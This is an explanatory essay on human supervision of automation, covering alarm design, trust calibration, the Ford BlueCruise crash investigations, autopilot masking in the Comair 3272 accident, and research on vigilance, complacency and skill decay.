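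Professionals can work with many false alarms if they have another source of information. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Many had acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they were already watching the aircraft. A driver who has been reading has not been watching the road and has to rely on the alarm.

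### False alarms with a visible cause

A car may warn its driver about a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement. The driver did not need the warning but can see why the car gave it. In two simulator experiments, alarms of this kind did much less damage than alarms with no apparent reason.

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, compared collision warnings in a study of 64 drivers. For two of the groups, only 5 of 17 alarms were accurate. One group's needless alarms came at seemingly random moments, while the other's had a visible cause, such as a large vehicle straying into the lane. On a scale of 1 to 5, drivers' average trust was 2.5 for the seemingly random alarms, 3.8 for those with a visible cause, and 3.3 for a system that was always accurate. In most kinds of real danger, drivers used to alarms with a visible cause braked more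 often than any other group, while those used to seemingly random ones were more likely to swerve. But when a parked car suddenly pulled out at the end of the drive, the groups responded alike.

The alarms came much more often than on a real road. There were 17 in 27 minutes, whereas a road trial that Lees and Lee cite had about one every 100 miles. Over months of commuting, a driver might tire even of alarms they can explain.

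In *Cooperative warning systems*, Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016) measured how often drivers came within a second of a collision. Each of 80 drivers met 12 hidden hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. Some drivers also received eight false alarms. The warnings were a picture on the windscreen, with or without a tone.

| Warnings received | Near misses, picture and tone | Near misses, picture only |
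|---|---|---|
| All correct | 12% | 6% |
| 60% correct, false alarms unexplained | 19% | 9% |
| 60% correct, false alarms with a visible cause | 1% | 16% |

Without any warnings, drivers had near misses in 78% of the encounters, so even the worst system helped a lot. With the tone, unexplained false alarms clearly made things worse. The apparent gain from false alarms with a visible cause could be due to chance, as could all the differences in the last column, since each condition had only ten drivers. Naujoks and colleagues concluded that early warnings should be less urgent. They also cite a 2001 experiment in which both kinds of false alarm reduced compliance, so a visible cause does not always protect trust.

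These results favour monitors that can identify a reason for the warning, such as fog or a person at the kerb. A monitor that uses a neural network's internal values may correctly detect trouble but be unable to show the driver anything outside the car that explains the alarm.

### Asking for attention before control

A graded alert can avoid both late warnings and needless handovers. The car first prompts the driver to watch the road, and requests a takeover only if the danger becomes more certain. Looking up from a book is much less risky than grabbing the wheel, so the car can give the first alert at a lower level of certainty.

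Take the earlier example, in which a takeover request prevents 80 points of harm when the limit is real and does 10 when it is not. Suppose that a request to watch prevents 20 points and costs half a point. It is worth giving once q passes 0.5 ÷ 20.5, or 2.4%. The takeover request becomes the better choice when

80q − 10(1 − q) > 20q − 0.5(1 − q),

which happens at about 14%. Between those values the driver should watch, and a car with only one kind of alert would have to either stay silent or hand over too readily.

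In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested such a system in a simulator and analysed results from 38 drivers, who played games on a tablet while the car drove. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, the car played the spoken message "Please monitor". If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed 5 seconds before the car would hit them. Drivers braked 0.44 seconds sooner with this two-stage warning than with a takeover request alone. Braking at 8 m/s² for that extra time would slow the car by another 13 km/h. The two-stage warning also caused almost no needless interventions, as drivers braked only once at 114 crossings without pedestrians.

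The researchers then left out the second stage, so the car asked drivers to monitor the road but issued no takeover request when pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. All three said they had been relying on the request. The others braked later than they had with the request. People can thus learn to wait for the last stage of a graded alert, which is dangerous if the system's monitor misses the hazard.

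The experiment also favoured the first stage, because two in five of the graded system's requests to monitor led to a takeover. If hazards were rarer, the "cry wolf" effect could return for these requests. Lu and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the effect occurred because a car often reported low confidence when the driver did not need to act.

Adding more stages may not help. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk note in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that three-stage alarms can reduce the problems of two-state ones, but people may simplify a finer scale by ignoring its lower grades and obeying its higher ones. They then treat it as a two-state alarm with a stricter threshold, which a designer could have given them in the first place. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites an analysis by Sorkin and Woods (1985) in which a person and an alarm together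 outperformed the person alone only when the false-alarm rate was fairly low.

A stricter alarm misses more limits but can still lead to more successful responses. In a hypothetical example, if a lenient alarm catches 95% of limits and people act on 60% of its alerts, they respond to 57% of the limits. If a strict one catches 80% and people act on 95% of its alerts, they respond to 76%. The actual comparison depends on how much false alarms reduce compliance, and experiments have produced conflicting results on this. A manufacturer also has a reason to prefer the lenient alarm regardless of which leads to more responses, since it is easier to blame the maker for a missing warning than for one the driver ignored.

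## How operators notice a limit, and what hides it from them

The machine will reach some limits without triggering an alarm, whichever alarm the manufacturer chooses. The operator then has to notice from other evidence that the machine is about to fail. Part of that evidence is the operator's mental model, their idea of what the machine can and cannot do. A driver may know, for example, that the car handles snow badly. There may also be cues in the surroundings, such as brake lights or a row of cones. The machine may behave oddly, perhaps by wavering in its lane, or a display may show that it has missed something.

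*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) analysed interviews with 103 users of two Level 2 systems, Tesla's Autopilot and the trial version of its Full Self-Driving. Some drivers knew which junctions the car got wrong and took over before reaching them. Others reacted to heavy rain or missing lane markings, or to the car jerking the wheel or steering towards the next lane. Sometimes the car handed back control by itself, and a few drivers never found out why.

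A software update can make a driver's mental model out of date overnight. One driver tested every update on the same stretches of road, and if the system did something bad there several times, stopped using it until the next update. Few owners are likely to be so methodical. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited their drivers through online forums, and 30% were engineers. The interviews also cover only the limits that drivers noticed.

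A driver who takes over early doesn't learn whether the car would have coped. One driver sometimes took over before the car could turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, because finding out whether it would cope meant risking a crash. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some such interventions may have been unnecessary. A wary driver therefore gets little evidence that the car is more capable than they think, while a trusting driver may get no evidence that it is less capable until something goes badly wrong.

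### Trust that matches the machine

John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), call an operator's trust calibrated when it corresponds to what the automation can actually do. If p(c) is the probability that the machine performs acceptably in condition c, and t(c) is the operator's own estimate of that probability, trust is calibrated when

t(c) ≈ p(c) for every condition c.

Operators who overestimate what the system can do will watch it too little, while those who underestimate it will do needless work or switch it off when it would have helped.

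An operator can be right about a system's average reliability and still be wrong about its reliability in a particular condition. Suppose that cruise control responds correctly to 9,999 of every 10,000 vehicles it meets, but never brakes for the other one, a stationary vehicle approached at high speed. A driver who puts its reliability at 99.99% has the correct average, but its reliability in that one case is zero. Another year of ordinary driving will make the driver more confident without providing any evidence about that case. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and this driver's trust has very low resolution.

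### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

The cars in the two fatal Ford crashes of early 2024 had a gap of this kind. Both were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways at up to 80 mph (129 km/h). But Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). "Stationary" meant that the car's sensors had never registered the vehicle as moving.

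Ford told the NTSB that false alarms were the reason the car would not slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle, and a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. Since stopped vehicles are rare on a fast road, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. The decision is defensible as a choice about braking, but it makes the driver responsible for every stationary vehicle at those speeds, and the driver needs to know that. Ford's owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a system for avoiding crashes, but it did not mention the 65 mph limit.

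Below 65 mph, the car could slow for a stationary vehicle. Above that speed, it could do so only if the vehicle had braked to a halt in front of it, because the sensors had already registered that vehicle as moving. After months of watching the car handle queues, a driver could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it would stop for any stationary vehicle at any speed.

The cars also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system that remained available at higher speeds. It needed the radar and camera together to identify a hazard with high confidence, and Ford said it would not expect systems of that generation to identify a stationary vehicle with that confidence at high speed in the dark.

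#### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Investigators could not determine why, but its driver's blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the Texas legal limit for driving. The Ford approached at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. Its driver was heading home to Houston and following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was clearly visible from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds, away. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda shortly before. The Ford hit the Honda without braking, and the Honda's driver died.

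Seeing a vehicle is easier than seeing that it is stationary. The NTSB considered that the main cue would have been looming, the growth of an object's image as the observer approaches. For an object of width w at distance d, approached at speed v, the angle it fills grows at a rate of about

w × v ÷ d².

A commonly used estimate is that people start to notice this growth at about 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.75 metres wide approached at 33.4 m/s (74.7 mph), the rate reaches that value at

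d = √(1.75 × 33.4 ÷ 0.003) ≈ 140 metres,

which is 4.2 seconds before impact. If the driver then takes 1.5 seconds to react, 90 metres remain, and braking hard at 8 m/s² uses 70 of them. Steering into the next lane may take less room, and the Honda's lights, at least some of which were probably on, might have given it away sooner. An attentive driver thus had enough time, as the NTSB concluded, but not much to spare for looking elsewhere.

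#### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., the second Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane. He was getting out of his car, and the Prius driver was standing in the road. Both men died.

The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, above Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Tests also found cannabis. Two seconds before impact, a camera in the car photographed the driver facing forward and holding what looked like a phone just above the steering wheel.

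The car's combined radar and camera system also detected the stationary Elantra too late, first registering it 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence of 0, and emergency braking required 5. In the last 0.2 seconds the system requested a collision warning, which may never have reached the driver.

The shape of the road gave a driver travelling at 71 mph at least 5 seconds to see the Elantra before reaching it, and would have given almost 8 seconds at 45 mph. But another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them until late. The Ford had a feature that could adjust its speed to the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. The car's map also gave the limit as 55 mph because it did not include the roadworks.

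#### How the NTSB assigned the causes

In both cases, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. In San Antonio, it attributed this failure to distraction, probably by the navigation system, and attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane, which was possibly a result of its driver's impairment. In Philadelphia, the NTSB blamed alcohol, its effects possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by the phone, which it attributed to overreliance on and misuse of the automation. Driving about 27 mph over the limit contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise.

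Neither probable cause mentions the manual. The Philadelphia crash is weak evidence about hidden limits, because a drunk driver at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone might well have hit the Elantra in a car with no automation. The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence, because police saw no sign that the driver was intoxicated, he had no earlier crashes on his Texas record, and his car had covered nearly 12,000 miles. The NTSB believed that he understood what BlueCruise could and could not do, but he declined to be interviewed, so it is unclear whether he knew about the 65 mph restriction.

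### What the driver monitor measured

BlueCruise used a camera on the steering column to track the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away from the road for 5 seconds without a break, the car gave an alert. If the driver still did not look up, it gave further alerts and eventually braked. But even a 0.2-second glance at the road normally restarted the timer. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96% of a journey with their eyes off the road without ever receiving an alert.

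The San Antonio driver received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. The car's records also show where he was looking during the last 5 seconds. The distances below assume a constant speed of 33.4 m/s.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Distance to the Honda |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 167 to 120 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 to 107 m |
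| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 107 to 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 to 40 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 40 to 7 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 to 0 m |

He looked at the road for 1 second out of 5. Throughout that time, the monitor recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. No single look at the screen reached 2 seconds, the longest glance that NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car electronics recommend. Counting the two alerts, he had looked away for at least 14 of the last 34 seconds, but the monitor did not keep a running total.

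People often miss unexpected hazards in such short glances. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people could recognise a hazard from less than half a second of road video when half the clips contained one. In another experiment, only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of the hazards. A clear motorway at night is much more like the second experiment, because hazards there are rare.

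In Philadelphia, the monitor measured the direction of the driver's gaze but could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. It recorded the driver as attentive, with high confidence, for the last 5 seconds.

The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitors add up short distractions over time and distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at an object in front of it. Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, already requires cars to detect repeated glances to earn its top ratings. But a stricter monitor will raise more false alarms. Some of the drivers whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed had received warnings while holding the wheel, or because the camera could not see their eyes through sunglasses. Earlier research by Nordhoff and colleagues found that some Tesla users manipulated the steering wheel so that the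 car would register them as attentive.

### Watching the road and still crashing

Even a monitor that measured gaze perfectly would miss a driver who sees the hazard but does not act. Trent Victor, Emma Tivesten and colleagues studied this problem in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Each driver supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation would not avoid.

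Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise did not prevent these crashes. The researchers concluded that the problem was the drivers' expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act, much like the three drivers in Lu and colleagues' experiment who watched pedestrians step out while waiting for a takeover request.

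A test track may exaggerate the effect, since participants can assume they will be kept safe, and a bag looks less dangerous than a car. With only 76 drivers, the true share could also be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. But half an hour of good performance is less persuasive than months of it while commuting. The result also makes it doubtful that one more sentence in Ford's manual would have prevented the San Antonio crash. Drivers need accurate information to form an accurate mental model, but experience can override what they have read.

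### How automation can hide a decline

The Fords drove smoothly until impact because their systems had not identified a hazard that called for braking. Automation can also hide a limit by compensating for a problem so well that the operator sees no sign of it. Suppose that ice on one wing pulls an aircraft to the left and the autopilot steers right to cancel the pull. If d is the strength of the pull and u the autopilot's correction, the pilot sees only the difference,

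e = d − u.

The autopilot can apply corrections only up to a maximum U, called its authority. As long as d is below U, the autopilot can keep e at zero. In the invented example below, the pull grows by 1 unit every second and U is 20 units.

| Time | Pull to the left | Autopilot's correction | Pull the pilot can see | Authority left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5 | 5 | 0 | 75% |
| 15 s | 15 | 15 | 0 | 25% |
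| 20 s | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 21 s, autopilot on | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0% |
| 21 s, autopilot off | 21 | 0 | 21 | Pilot must supply it all |

For 20 seconds nothing seems wrong. If the autopilot then disconnects, the pilot has to deal with the whole accumulated problem at once. The information needed for a warning was already in u, and an alert at half authority would have come 10 seconds before the limit.

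#### Comair flight 3272

The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) describes a similar case. On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer 120 with 29 people on board, was descending towards Detroit on autopilot. A thin, rough layer of ice had probably formed on its wings. The pilots may not have been able to see it, according to the NTSB's findings, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hosts online as *Comair Findings*.

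An air traffic controller had told the crew to slow to 150 knots. The aircraft's published stalling speed at 24,000 pounds with its flaps up was 114 knots, so 150 appeared to leave plenty of room. But ice had narrowed the range of conditions in which the aircraft could fly safely, and it began to show signs of losing control at about 155 knots.

The flight recorder shows that at 15:54:10, with the aircraft banked at about 23 degrees in a left turn, the autopilot began to move the control wheel to the right, against the turn. The bank kept steepening as the wheel moved further right. Nearly 11 seconds later, the captain remarked on the low-speed indicator, and then called for power. At 15:54:24 the bank passed 45 degrees and the autopilot disconnected. In less than 2 seconds, the wheel swung from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left, and the aircraft rolled to a bank of about 140 degrees, most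 of the way upside down. The cockpit recording ended 16 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and nobody survived.

This autopilot hid less than the one in the table, because for about 14 seconds before it disconnected, the instruments showed a steepening bank and the wheel was turning right during a left turn. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft needing more and more right wheel. The crew could not feel this while the autopilot flew a series of turns, descents and speed changes. The NTSB's findings list this lack of feel among the circumstances that may have kept them from noticing the decline.

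Masking was one of several factors in the accident. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the FAA's failure to set adequate certification standards and minimum speeds for flight in ice, and to ensure that US airlines adopted an approved de-icing procedure. The crew's decision to fly slowly with the flaps up contributed. Their airline, Comair, had also given them poor guidance from which to build a mental model. A 1995 memo told pilots not to fly below 160 knots in icing conditions, but a bulletin the next year set a minimum of 170 knots that applied only when climbing on autopilot or circling in a holding pattern. Comair also told pilots to wait for at least a quarter of an inch of ice before inflating the rubber de-icing boots on the wings, although Embraer had by then advised using them at the first sign of ice.

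One remedy is to make the autopilot disconnect sooner. AINonline's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) describes an FAA order for another aircraft, the Mitsubishi MU-2, whose autopilot could keep raising the nose until the aircraft stalled. The order required a device to disconnect the autopilot before that point. The pilot then takes over with more margin, but may still be surprised. Flying by hand in ice avoids the masking but adds work in bad weather.

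A driver with hands on the wheel can feel when a lane-centring system is steering against a soft tyre or a strengthening crosswind, but hands-free driving removes this cue.

### Displays of what the machine has missed

If operators cannot feel a problem, a display might let them see it. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this for silent failures with 48 drivers in a simulator. On a city route, each driver met six hazards that the car did not respond to, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. One group had no extra display. A second saw coloured boxes, overlaid on the road ahead, around everything the car had detected. A third saw the car's planned path as a green line, and a fourth saw both the boxes and the line. The displays' only hint of a failure was a pedestrian without a box, or a green line running straight through a pedestrian.

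Compared with no display, the boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness (their grasp of what was around them and what would happen next) by 0.6 points. These ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7. Most of the gain disappeared when the green line was also shown. The line had a larger effect on trust, raising it by 16 points on its own and 21 with the boxes (ratings ranged from 0 to 91). None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, which they did in 186 of 218 recorded failures. Drivers who reported better awareness took over more often, so the boxes may have helped indirectly, but this result is tentative because only 12 drivers used each display.

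The display raised drivers' trust in the car, but they gave their ratings just after the car had failed to deal with a hazard, so the increase may have been unwarranted. However, a driver who can see the car's plan can check it, which may justify more trust. The experiment did not compare drivers' trust with the car's actual reliability, so it cannot show whether the increase was warranted.

The test was also easier than real driving in some ways. Drivers had practised on a silent failure and then met another every few minutes. Turning the wheel by 10 degrees or pressing the brake a tenth of the way counted as a takeover, and the simulator then paused, so nobody had to complete the manoeuvre. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before the collision. A car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres in that time and needs 12 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s².

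Other displays show how uncertain the machine is. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues had 59 people supervise a simulated car in snow. Those who saw a continuous indication of the car's ability to drive itself took over faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They trusted the car less than the other drivers did. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath found that a symbol for uncertainty gave drivers more time before a collision when the automation failed, and that drivers trusted the car more when it had the symbol.

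The two results need not conflict. It makes sense for drivers to trust a car less when it is struggling in snow, and a car that displays its uncertainty may still deserve more trust than one that doesn't. It is more worrying that drivers looked away more when they had an indicator. If the car makes an error while its estimated uncertainty is low, the indicator gives no warning, and the driver may be looking elsewhere because they were relying on it.

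A system can display some limits without estimating uncertainty. Ford's instrument panel had separate icons for hands-free and hands-on driving. Another icon could have come on above 65 mph to show that cruise control would no longer slow for stationary vehicles. This would have required only a speed reading. Drivers might have learned to ignore an icon that was lit for most of every motorway trip, but they would at least have been able to see a limit that the manual left out.

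### What a remote ship operator cannot feel

Operators who work far from the machine depend on displays for almost everything. An officer on a ship's bridge can feel the hull slam into a wave or the engines' vibration change, hear the wind rise, or smell smoke. *Ship Sense* (Prison, Dahlman and Lundh, 2013) is named after the feel that experienced navigators have for how a vessel is responding to its surroundings. An operator on shore has camera pictures and numbers instead.

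When an autopilot masks a problem by compensating for it, the problem is harder to detect from shore than on board. Suppose an autopilot holds a ferry on course in a strengthening crosswind by using more and more rudder. An officer on board feels the ferry lean and hears the wind, but an operator on shore sees a steady course on the chart, and will learn that the rudder is close to its limit only if the screen shows the rudder angle and the operator looks at it. Shallow water can also make a ship vibrate and respond sluggishly, which a person on the bridge may notice before checking the depth.

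Engineers can reproduce some of these cues with microphones, motion sensors or a moving chair. Remote operators can also have views that a bridge lacks, such as those from infrared cameras on every side, and they don't get seasick. But designers have to decide in advance which cues to send ashore, so they may leave out an unfamiliar noise that an officer on the bridge could notice.

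## What supervising a machine does to the person who must take over

Even an operator with excellent displays may be poorly prepared to take control, because supervising a machine for hours or years changes them. The classic account is Lisanne Bainbridge's paper on chemical plants and flight decks, written when she was a psychologist at University College London.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to include the rare and difficult cases, and must also check that the machine is working.

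Her second premise is that people are bad at such checking. She cited vigilance experiments by Mackworth and wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When the computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

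The third premise is that skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and must correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. The operator then has trouble telling whether a swinging reading comes from the fault or from their own corrections. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

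Bainbridge argued that because people take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But automation has left them with less skill, and the emergency adds work. Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to take over, may need the most spending on operator training.

The first premise describes a habit of designers, which they can change. Bainbridge recommended that a process shut itself down automatically where that is simple and cheap, much as a Level 4 car pulls over. Automating routine work can also help people with the difficult part. She cites an experiment in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning in more depth during aircraft emergencies, presumably because they had time to think. They reported planning less in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, which the autopilot was handling.

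One objection to the second premise is that a busy street is not a display on which very little happens. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that engineers treat human variability as a liability when training, procedures and automation would seldom work without it. That is a good reply to designers who want to eliminate the operator, but it doesn't show that people can stay attentive. Practice can slow the loss of skills, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift.

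Researchers often describe the result as being "out of the loop", a phrase that covers several different problems. Suppose a driver supervising a car fails to avoid a stopped lorry. Her attention may have flagged after an hour of watching. She may have been alert but unaware that the next lane was free. She may have known what to do but steered badly because she had hardly driven manually for a year. Or she may have been reading messages because the car had never failed to detect a lorry before. A rest break would help with flagging attention but not with steering that is poor from lack of practice.

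### Falling vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare events over a long period. Supervisors often find this task tiring, so a decline in vigilance does not necessarily mean they were too relaxed. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and look out for hazards. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They rated the work as demanding and stressful.

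Rice University's *Warning* (2019) describes a second experiment, in which researchers told 60 licensed drivers that they would not need the steering wheel or pedals and asked them to watch for dangerous vehicles, such as ones stopped unsafely at a junction or intruding into their lane. According to Electronics360, the drivers' accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes. That is a serious loss, although well short of the "impossible" in Bainbridge's account.

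The participants knew that hazards would come and had nothing else to do. Hazards are much rarer on a real motorway, which makes them easier to miss, but drivers also have more at stake than the participants did. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings from studies of real and simulated partial automation about both mental workload and how much drivers look away from the road.

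### Lost situation awareness

A person can be wide awake and still not know what is going on. Bainbridge pointed out that people who control a process remember the results of their recent predictions and decisions, and that this knowledge takes time to build up. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The UN lane-keeping rules normally allow a driver 10 seconds to take over. A road is much simpler than a refinery, but a driver looking up from a film also has to work out which cars are nearby and what they are about to do.

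Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions at one of five levels of control, from deciding unaided to leaving everything to an expert system, a program that recommends choices using stored rules. When the program failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide without it. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out. If they are right, making a driver watch the road would not fully restore awareness.

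Automation does not always have this effect. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared levels of automation in another laboratory task and found that awareness tended to rise with automation. De Winter, Happee, Martens and Stanton (2014) reviewed driving experiments and found that drivers of automated cars could be more aware than manual drivers if they had a reason to look for objects around them, and less aware if they took up other tasks. Automation frees some of a person's attention, and their awareness depends on how they use it.

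Some critics doubt that situation awareness is a useful concept. It is circular if the only evidence that a pilot lost awareness is that the pilot crashed. Researchers can avoid this by measuring awareness separately, for instance by freezing a simulator and asking the pilot where the other aircraft are. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) defends the concept with Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. Of those that used objective measures, 89% found that awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. That correlation accounts for about 21% of the variation in performance, so other factors matter too.

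### Decayed skill

Vigilance can fall within an hour, while skills take months or years to fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for signs of skill loss in 16 airline pilots. They had the pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

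The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. The researchers suggested that pilots may keep these skills better if they stay mentally engaged while the automation flies.

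Bainbridge had expected the fine timing of physical control to suffer especially, so this result corrects part of her third premise and supports the rest. The researchers had not tested the same pilots years earlier, so they did not measure decay directly. These pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Bainbridge worried more about later generations, who would supervise machines without ever having done the job themselves, and an experiment on experienced captains cannot show how such people would cope.

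### Complacency

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it has been working well. The person could detect a failure but is attending to something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their participants kept a target centred and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, while for others it alternated between 87.5% and about 56% of faults caught.

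People whose automation varied in reliability detected 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for those whose automation had constant reliability. The 33% figure averages people with consistently good automation and people with consistently poor automation, so consistency seems to have affected detection more than how good the automation was. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught almost every failure, so they were able to see the faults but stopped looking for them when they had other work to do.

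They were not obviously wrong to do this. Someone with three tasks has to neglect one of them at any moment, and it is sensible to choose the one that usually runs without help. A researcher needs some standard for how often the person should have checked before calling this complacency. The San Antonio BlueCruise driver, who looked at the road for one of the last five seconds, is easier to judge because supervising the car was his main task.

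A further aid may create the same problem if people come to rely on it. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined a simulated air traffic control task that combined advanced automation with a simpler aid, which highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. Having both could help when only the advanced automation failed. When the highlighting also failed, participants were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention.

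Complacency, in which an operator doesn't check the machine, also differs from automation bias. Macnamara (2026) describes automation bias as favouring information from an automated system over a human expert's, even when the system's is less accurate. An operator with this bias may have the right answer available and still prefer the machine's.

### The automation conundrum

Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, calls the combination of these effects the automation conundrum. The more capable and reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to know the critical information and be able to take over. People have little reason to check a machine that seldom fails and few chances to practise, and they understand the situation less well when they do less of the thinking themselves.

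This doesn't mean that better automation is more dangerous overall. If a car fails F times in a million kilometres and its supervisor misses a share m of those failures, the number that nobody catches is

U = F × m.

The conundrum says that m rises as F falls. The result depends on which changes faster, as these invented figures show.

| Failures per million km | Share the supervisor misses | Failures nobody catches |
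|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |

Halving the failure rate makes this car more dangerous, because the supervisor then misses three times as large a share of the failures. But once the car fails less than once per million kilometres, it is safer than the original even if the supervisor catches none of its failures. The danger is greatest in between, where failures are still frequent enough to need a supervisor but too rare to keep one ready. A manufacturer improving a Level 2 car may have to pass through that range, so it cannot assume that each improvement makes the car and driver together safer.

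### The lumberjack dispute

Researchers have tested the related "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. It predicts that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but harms it when the automation fails. The degree is higher if the machine takes on later stages of a task, for example by choosing an action as well as gathering information, or has more authority at a given stage. Most of the dispute leaves aside reliability, which is separate from degree and is the other half of Endsley's conundrum.

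The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, whose findings Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, later defended. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and ranked the results by quality, counting any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They then calculated Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

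τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation came with a higher result, and −1 that every increase came with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
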